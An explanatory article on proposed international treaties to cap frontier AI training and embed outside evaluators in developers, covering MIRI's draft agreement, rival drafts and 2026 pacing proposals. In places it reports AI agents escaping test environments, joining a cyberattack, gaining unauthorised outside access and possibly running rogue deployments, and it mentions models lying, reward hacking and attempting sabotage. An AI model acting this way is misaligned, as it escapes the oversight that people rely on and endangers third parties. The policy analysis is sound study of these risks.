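# International treaties to restrict dangerous AI training and open frontier developers to outside scientists

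## What a treaty on AI training would govern

A treaty on AI training would govern how companies and governments build the most capable AI models, not how people use them afterwards. Researchers, campaigners, company leaders and some governments have proposed such rules since 2023. Some proposals would ban or cap the largest training runs, the computations that produce or improve a model. Others would allow these runs under certain conditions, and many would place independent scientists inside the companies that carry them out. As of December 2026, no such binding treaty is in force.

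The rules would apply to frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Any country can regulate the developers on its own soil, but advocates also want an agreement between states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects their reasons from the proposals: the hardware comes through a global supply chain, so checking how it is used requires international cooperation; harm from AI would cross borders; and competing states have a motive to neglect safety. However, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), American law alone might control frontier development for a while if export controls on chips and very strong security around models preserved the American lead.

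### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It gains its abilities through training rather than having them written by hand. Software feeds it examples and, whenever it errs, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The finished weights are a very large file, and anyone who has that file has the model.

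The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training a model. Developers first gather and clean the data. They then pre-train the model in the first large training run, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Post-training adds skills and shapes behaviour, using less computing power and much more human labour. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a positive signal for good outputs and a negative one for bad outputs. The signal can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers alternate this training with tests until they are satisfied with the results.

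Developers then connect the model to filters, tools and an interface, and put it to use. A company's own staff can use the model well before the company offers it to customers or the public. Developers keep working on the model after release, because further fine-tuning can add abilities without a new pre-training run.

A rule could apply at any of these points. Before pre-training, a government could forbid runs above a certain size or require a permit for them. During post-training, it could require the developer to show evidence of safety before going on. In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed a similar requirement in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued for structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Later still, a government could require tests for dangerous abilities before staff start using a model widely,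 or before the public gets it. The choice of point has grown more important because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power during inference (the running of a finished model). A rule that covered only pre-training would therefore miss a growing share of the progress.

Regulation after deployment covers who uses a product, what they use it for, and what the seller must do when something goes wrong. Before deployment, regulators must deal with an activity inside a company, and outsiders can see little of it. Policymakers and the public know least about models that only a developer's own staff use.

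### Why advocates want rules before release

Companies and outside testers have long concentrated on testing models just before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that this is not enough. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, even while it is still on the company's servers. Thieves can steal the weights, and employees can misuse the model in secret. The model itself can also pursue goals nobody intended, during training or while staff are using it, and try to sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere.

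METR also argued that a company that sees trouble can end the risk from a public service or internal use by stopping that use, but halting a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights already exist. METR compared this to research on dangerous pathogens and to nuclear technology, where society demands strong security long before anyone deploys anything. It still wanted companies to keep running tests before release, which it considered probably necessary but certainly insufficient.

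In January 2025 this argument was largely about the future. In July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents, AI models that act on their own through software tools, broke out of a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company paused again in September after another agent under test got onto the internet. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, through an internet connection they had by accident, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026). Between its two pauses, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that developing and testing models internally becomes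 riskier as the models become more capable.

These incidents confirm one of METR's three worries, misbehaviour before release. They provide little evidence about theft or misuse by insiders, for which METR offered reasoning but no cases. They also don't prove that a treaty is the remedy. OpenAI stopped its own training twice without one, although the September escape came only about a month after the company had announced tighter controls.

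Rules adopted too early may also be ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma". Much of the disagreement about a treaty is over which error would be worse.

### Compute, FLOP and chips

Most proposals for limiting training measure compute (computing resources) by counting arithmetic operations. One FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Engineers estimate that total with a rule of thumb, multiplying six by the number of weights in the network and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A network with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, FLOP.

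A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a training run is illegal, must be declared or brings extra duties. It works as a first filter because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. The pattern comes from past results and may not always hold, so the filter is rough.

The largest training runs are hard to do in a small room because they need thousands of chips and megawatts of power. A leading data-centre chip of 2023 sustained roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training. At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 3,200 chips for three months, and a run of 10^26 would occupy 32,000. Each chip with its share of the server draws a little over a kilowatt, so the larger run would need some 40 megawatts before cooling. The thresholds in the international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed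 range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. One such chip could reach the lowest threshold in a month, while the highest would affect only organisations with thousands of chips.

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's equivalent, tensor processing units (TPUs). Few firms can make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Scher and Thiergart regard this narrow supply chain as the best place to start monitoring, since a government can track physical goods from a factory to a data centre far more easily than it can track ideas or code. Tracking chips would still give incomplete control over training, because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations and developers can spread one run across many smaller sites.

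### Treaties, declarations, laws and promises

An international agreement on AI could be a binding treaty or a political declaration. A treaty creates legal obligations for the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI is one, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no cap on training. A political declaration records what governments jointly believe or intend, but is not legally binding. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments acknowledged that the most capable AI could cause serious harm and agreed to cooperate on understanding it.

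National law applies within one country's jurisdiction, while the European Union's AI Act applies across a bloc of countries. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. It places additional duties on the developer of such a model but does not forbid the training run.

Before the 2025 Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published an update on the voluntary commitments it had made at the earlier government summits in Bletchley and Seoul. Its main internal policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers development as well as release. If a model under development reaches the level of danger that the company labels "Critical", OpenAI commits to putting safeguards in place during development, whatever its release plans. A voluntary commitment can therefore apply earlier in training than many laws do, but nobody outside the company has the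 authority to enforce it. Under the framework, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the company's board oversees the decision.

### Limiting, giving access, verifying and enforcing

If the United States and China agreed to bar developers from training runs above 10^26 FLOP, that limit alone would give neither country a reason to believe that the other was complying.

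Verification supplies that reason. Scher and Thiergart use the word for any process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. Inspectors might count the chips in a data centre, then compare the operator's records of their use with the electricity meters. Enforcement begins when a party decides how to respond to a breach, for example by protesting, imposing sanctions or cutting off the supply of chips. A state can be good at one and bad at the other. Because the two can overlap, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, urge caution about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of them as a penalty. They also warn that perfect verification of a bad rule achieves little. A model might still be dangerous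 even if inspectors proved that its training run stayed below the permitted ceiling.

Access lets outsiders examine a developer's models, records and staff, whether or not any limit applies. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would host Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to study its models, safeguards and monitoring. An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside expert with continuing, employee-like access, may discover much that a chip inspector would not, such as whether a model deceives its testers. But the evaluator cannot stop a training run unless someone grants that power.

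### Two halves of one subject

Proposals for a treaty have two halves, limits on training and access for scientists, and each depends on the other. Unless someone can check whether developers keep to the limits, states may refuse to restrain themselves for fear that a rival will not, as Baker and colleagues argue. Access without agreed limits yields only information, as happened in METR's pilot study of early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential facts about how staff used and monitored them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not ones that would withstand serious efforts to remove them. The finding was significant,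 but nobody was obliged to act on it. Any of the companies could also have quietly withdrawn from the study before approving the release of its non-public information.

People hold four broad positions on these two halves. The positions overlap in places, since people who want a halt usually also want outside scientists inside the companies, but differ in what developers would be allowed to do.

| Position | What developers could do | What outside scientists could do |
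|---|---|---|
| Halt large-scale training | Train smaller models, and start no run above an agreed limit | Confirm that the halt is holding |
| Continue under agreed conditions | Train large models as long as they meet shared safety requirements or keep to an agreed pace | Check the conditions before and during training |
| Open developers to outside scientists | Train at any size, unless a separate rule limits them | Examine models, training and safeguards from inside, and report what they find |
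| Reject a binding treaty | Train as national law and their own commitments allow | Enter where a developer invites them or national law requires it |

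## The case for halting large-scale training

People who want a halt favor tighter restrictions on developers than anyone else in this debate does. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has made the case in the most detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument and includes a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The paper appeared again in July 2026 in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference.

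Proponents of a halt argue that present methods cannot reliably give a superintelligence goals that match what people want (alignment). They also argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger people around the world, and that nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce one. They conclude that large-scale training must stop worldwide until developers can do it safely.

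### Can present methods align a superintelligence?

Engineers cannot write a goal directly into a model's weights, nor can they say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. Scher and colleagues point to failures on problems that should be easier than aligning a superintelligence. Users still find "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to do what its developer tried to prevent. Models also lie to users and "reward hack", meaning they score well without doing the intended task. A far more capable system with slightly wrong goals might disempower humanity either deliberately, to stop people from building rivals, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

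In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues rely on a weaker claim. They note that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10% and argue that no government would accept such odds from a nuclear plant. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

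This version is easier to defend, because someone who expects alignment to succeed can still want a halt. But it depends on a probability that nobody has measured. The survey records researchers' beliefs about a kind of system that has never existed. The failures of current models show that developers do not fully control systems weaker than a superintelligence, but they don't show that developers will never achieve control. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend their claim about alignment.

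Critics might reply that AI could solve the alignment problem, in which case a short pause might be enough. OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, aimed to automate alignment research, and a team at Anthropic has a similar focus. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous and harder to trust. They concede that the plan might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but call it an irresponsible gamble. This is a good reason not to count on automated alignment research, but it does not rule out a middle range in which models are useful researchers and people can still check their work.

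### Why would one country's restraint not be enough?

A misaligned superintelligence would spread beyond the country that built it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States halted large-scale training, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about developers elsewhere, the next one would probably reach the same point in a couple of years.

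The usual alternative to a halt is to build defences and adapt, as societies do with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, because some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are much cheaper than the defence against them. Even where defence would eventually succeed, attackers may get capable AI before anyone has secured the power grid or the banks. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of weapon that nobody has prepared for. However, they do not estimate how large the defenders' disadvantage would be. If several developers reached similar abilities at about the same time, defenders would have comparable systems, and a single misaligned one might be unable to overpower everyone else.

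### Why not wait for clearer signs of danger?

Scher and colleagues argue against letting training continue while testing each model and halting only when a test shows something alarming. They say nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they propose limiting compute because a government can measure it.

Stopping late is also much harder than stopping early. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. Its developer could not prove to a rival state that every copy was gone, since training leaves copies on many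 chips.

This is the strongest part of MIRI's case, because it holds however likely extinction is. But it doesn't show where the ceiling should be if nobody knows which training run would be dangerous, and the same reasoning would have supported a halt several years ago. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses. They chose low ones because they think a ceiling set too high would do far more harm than one set too low.

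### Is a worldwide halt worth its price?

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They also acknowledge that people would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money.

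They also admit that authoritarian governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, since a private company may build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. That danger arises only if the superintelligence obeys its makers, whereas the main argument for a halt is that it probably would not. Both dangers can be real, because nobody knows whether it would obey. But governments would have their new powers from the first day of the treaty, to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

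### The MIRI agreement, article by article

Article I commits each member not to build superintelligence or permit activities that materially advance toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the article presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build it.

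Article III creates a coalition under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus. A technical body runs the system day to day. In an emergency, its head can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Article IV sets the limits on training.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
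|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for post-training, including any further training of a model older than the agreement | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and planned compute, uses only techniques on an approved list, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |

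Developers had already trained models above the ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low to leave a margin in case better algorithms made smaller runs more dangerous. The separate limit on post-training deals with models whose weights are already public. Governments cannot recall those models, but they can stop anyone from improving them on a large scale. The technical body could permit bigger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

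Article V would require every member, within 120 days, to register all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring them into monitored facilities. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips, but would still own them and could use them remotely.

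The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. At half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. An undeclared cluster could therefore secretly complete a small run that is supposed to be monitored, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow. Twenty such clusters could reach 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks if they worked together without losing efficiency, so the agreement forbids owners to link small clusters and restricts research on training across many sites.

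Article VI would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility and let the council cap annual production. Article VII would use inspectors, cameras and technical measurements to check what the chips are doing, and would require operators to switch off any chips that could not be checked well enough. Article IX covers compliance checks for the research limits in Article VIII. Article X would give inspectors access to suspected sites within 24 hours and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

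Article XI gives a member accused of a violation five days to explain itself. Article XIII lets the technical body test newly trained models that the agreement permits, to see whether its limits are still low enough. Article XIV allows only the council to amend the agreement, so other members would be bound by changes they had no vote on.

#### Countries outside the agreement

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, although non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries. If a state appeared to be building superintelligence, Article XII would have members try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it would allow them to sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its facilities.

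Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression if it was necessary and proportionate. A non-member would have made no such promise and might retaliate, so this article could start the kind of war the agreement is also meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. They caution that precedents show only that states can take such measures, not that the measures work.

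A member that wanted to leave would give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It would still be subject to Article XII after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

#### What stays legal and how the halt ends

People could keep using ChatGPT and other existing models. Researchers could train small models freely and build specialised systems for drug discovery, diagnosis or climate modelling. Factories could continue making chips under supervision. A halt would therefore mainly mean giving up future improvements rather than products people already use.

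The agreement has no end date, and its articles set no conditions for ending the halt. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Since the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place against the other's wishes.

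### Two other draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP two years earlier. Developers training models above 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they were following safety rules, such as outside audits and protection against theft. Each state would prepare an emergency plan and test it regularly to prove that it could stop a training run at the threshold or cut off access to a dangerous model. States would also set up a hotline between leaders and protect whistleblowers, though Miotti did not specify what form that protection would take.

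The draft is short and leaves inspection and enforcement largely to an agency that states would negotiate later. It is stricter than MIRI's in one respect, because it prohibits possessing and using systems above the ceiling as well as developing them. Read literally, it would have outlawed dozens of models that people were already using by 2025.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has the same training limits and much of the same wording as the MIRI agreement but distributes power differently. Its 15-seat council, with permanent places for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would decide most matters by majority, so the United States or China could be outvoted. The MIRI agreement gives each of them a veto, which makes it easier for the two leading AI powers to accept but gives other countries less reason to regard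 it as fair.

| | Miotti | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited training | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training |
| Training under supervision | From 10^21 FLOP | From 10^22 FLOP; silence from the agency for 30 days counts as approval | From 10^22 FLOP; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
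| Who can change the ceiling | Member states, and later an agency | A 15-seat council, by majority | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Research | No ban; members lower the ceiling as algorithms improve | Broad limits, including on AI methods other than machine learning | Narrower limits, aimed at progress toward superintelligence |

### Restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues call research restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. They include the restrictions because they think a compute cap would fail if better algorithms could keep making AI more capable despite it.

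They expect three kinds of advance to weaken the monitoring of compute. Ordinary progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year on the estimate they use, and Barnett reports estimates as high as 60. Work that takes 10^24 FLOP today would fall below the monitored level in a little over four years at the slower rate, or just over one year at the faster rate. A single discovery can also cut the requirement suddenly, as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) did by about sevenfold. Finally, someone might develop a different kind of AI that needs few chips.

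Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of work:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it needs;
- methods for training across scattered sites or getting around the limits;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An office within the technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which members monitor, and "banned" research, which they prevent. Nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research. The book's companion draft goes further and restricts any research into AI methods beyond machine learning, even if it seems unlikely to lead to superintelligence.

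#### Could governments enforce the research limits?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including interviews, whistleblower rewards, auditors inside companies, automatic code review, monitoring software on researchers' computers, review of papers before publication, and sting operations. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, a manageable number to watch. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and lost investment would cut research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

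Enforcing the limits on research would depend mostly on watching people, because watching chips would help less than it does with large training runs. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett, which found that developers had worked out about half of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s. A researcher could do the same on a cluster that the MIRI agreement leaves undeclared. A secret group would still need more chips eventually, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones and the group would have to find out which of its own ideas work at scale.

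Interviews and whistleblowers become less likely to expose a secret project as AI takes over research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the work, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but few human experts who could reveal it. Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify the limits.

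#### The objection from freedom of inquiry

The restrictions would let officials decide which ideas people may study and share. Scher and colleagues want them to be narrow, with exemptions for work on specific applications. But a technique invented for a medical model may also improve general-purpose AI, and Scher admits that predicting the effects of research is inherently difficult. The technical body could also redraw the boundary later, so a doctoral student could not be sure a project would still be legal when it was finished. Scher warns that governments could misuse the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

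The objection has legal force in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably protects commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. If the government classified such research to stop its publication, courts would treat the order as a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume that these bans are unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher support classification in principle, and one of them also drafted the MIRI agreement, but they still regard this test as the largest obstacle to classification.

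The test is especially hard to meet under MIRI's argument. A government lawyer would have to persuade a judge that a particular paper posed an immediate threat, but MIRI's case for stopping early is that nobody knows which training run or discovery would lead to superintelligence. Licences for large training runs face a lower legal barrier, according to Mark and Scher.

Supporters of research limits can point to nuclear physics. Before the United States had an official system of atomic secrecy, Leo Szilard and other physicists chose to withhold some of their results. One unpublished finding showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite's properties wrongly, gave up on it and never obtained enough of the heavy water they tried instead. Secrecy may well have slowed them. But anyone building a bomb also needed huge industrial plants, whereas half of the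 AI techniques in Barnett's study needed no more than a few chips. Knowledge of how to build large models has also already spread through many companies and universities.

The objection is right that research limits would have significant drawbacks and be hard to enact in at least one essential country, but a compute cap may still not last without them. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months. A country that refused them on principle could still adopt a cap, but should expect it to hold back AI for only a limited time.

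### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. In the version published in July 2026, they still say that the political will does not exist. They therefore sketch a gradual route in which the two governments would start with a joint declaration and secure channels between officials, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept binding limits. MIRI's Technical Governance Team uses the term "Off Switch" for the equipment, laws and institutions that would make a halt possible. Barnett recommends building parts of it now, for example by tracking chips and keeping chip production in a few places, so that governments can still choose to halt training later.

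They also admit that technical progress could defeat the scheme. It was designed for a world where governments need to control training but can let people run existing models freely. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. That judgement has become less secure as developers hand more of their research to AI. Barnett says there is no clear point of no return, and that governments may recognise one only after passing it.

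Barnett takes this as a reason to act early, but it also means governments could adopt the agreement too late without knowing it. If a model capable of automating AI research already existed, a ban on large training runs would not contain it. Governments would also have to control who runs that model and for what purpose, even on clusters that may be too small for the agreement to cover.

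## The case for letting training continue under agreed conditions

Many people who share MIRI's fear of AI that builds better AI would still let developers train larger models, but only under certain conditions. A developer that failed to meet them would have to slow down or stop until it had fixed the problem. This approach would keep most of the benefits that a halt would give up, but somebody would have to judge, for each model, whether the developer had done enough.

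### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues followed their review of earlier proposals with their own. Under their treaty, the judging would be done by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that Britain, the United States, Japan and others have set up to test advanced models. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and they think it can work only if both the United States and China join.

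The institutes would start by choosing a compute threshold, for which Scholefield and colleagues give no figure. They would also decide how to count operations, revise the threshold over time, and add other measures if compute proved too crude. Cloud providers, which rent out chips, would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one uses, so that a developer could not easily cross the threshold unnoticed on rented machines.

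A developer above the threshold would then face two kinds of audit. Staff from a safety institute or another public body would examine the model during training, at intervals the institutes had approved, with access to some or all of its inner workings. They would look for signs that people might lose control of the model, that it might malfunction in other ways, or that criminals could misuse it. Accredited private firms could audit the company itself, checking its protection against theft, its procedures for managing risk, and its safety culture, a nuclear industry term for whether an organisation puts safety first. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency judge safety culture by reading a plant's documents and interviewing its staff.

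The institutes could also demand a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk stays below a set level. Nuclear regulators in the United States say the chance of damage to a reactor's core should be under 1 in 10,000 a year. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model.

If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but they do not give it the power to stop a training run.

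They are less clear about who bears the burden of proof. They write that the institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer, but also that a pause follows when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts it on the institutes. An institute that could not establish whether the risk was acceptable would not know what to do, and that may well be the usual situation. Small changes to the wording of a test can change a model's score considerably, and Britain's institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. A model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice build a weapon.

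The treaty would also depend on trust between institutes. Each might get deep access only to models from its own country, so China would have to accept American findings about American models, and vice versa. In early 2025 China had no official institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together performed the same functions.

Some earlier proposals would reserve the largest runs for an international laboratory. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for example, would let only that laboratory train above 10^23 FLOP and would prohibit all runs above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues make no exception for such a laboratory, so a joint project of many governments would face the same auditors as a private company.

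### The pacing proposals of 2026

In 2026 employees of AI companies began to ask for pacing, which means slowing but not halting the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the total later reached 1,171. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

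The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing "automated AI development". Its signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to use it. They argued that under intense competitive pressure, no company or country could slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

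#### Amodei's three steps

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned the idea into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Every frontier developer would host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help with part of this because some coordination between competitors is legally difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei did not insist on taking the steps in this order and expected some to be much harder than others.

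#### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an early outline for American legislation. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, quotes much of it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Under Amodei's outline, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check the companies' safety practices. The government could block a training run, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

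The newest element deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much or all of the work of building their more capable successors. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make later models more capable. Its researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

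This rule would address a danger that a cap on large training runs misses, because it restricts what a company does with a model that already exists. But the rule depends on the word "significantly", and a company that improved its models in many small steps might argue that no single step was significant enough to trigger it.

Amodei's final element is a set of capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold without matching gains in safety and security, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and California may do so. CBS News reports in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* that the state's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill with its own "speed limits".

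Anthropic also adopted weaker versions of some of these rules for itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones, though it can use the model immediately for safety and security work. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Parekh adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who already had. According to Parekh, Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

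#### OpenAI's successive thresholds

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company call for continued work on smarter AI and for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Before passing each threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards. The limits would rise as confidence in safety improved and as people became more capable.

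The first check would test whether people can still monitor a model well enough to notice when it misbehaves. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. However, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to pass. The proposal therefore leaves out the terms that developers would fight over.

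OpenAI had addressed the international side on 21 September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It proposed a mechanism to make national and international standards compatible, with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents, and wanted the United States to lead. The same post lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, with people remaining part of the process. OpenAI thus proposes checks on the development of automated research while pursuing it as a matter of policy. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company promised more concrete proposals on pacing soon.

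Much of what companies have announced under the name of pacing applies to one country or one company.

| Proposal | International | National | Binding only the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | Threshold, audits and duty to pause, agreed by treaty | Each state enforces a pause on its own developers | Nothing |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | A joint effort to develop tools for pacing | A request to the US government to support it | Nothing |
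| Amodei, September | Standards shared by companies in democracies; later, agreements with authoritarian states | Government support for coordination between companies | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic |
| Amodei, November | Little beyond the September plan | Five elements of a US law | A 14-day wait and a delay to pretraining |
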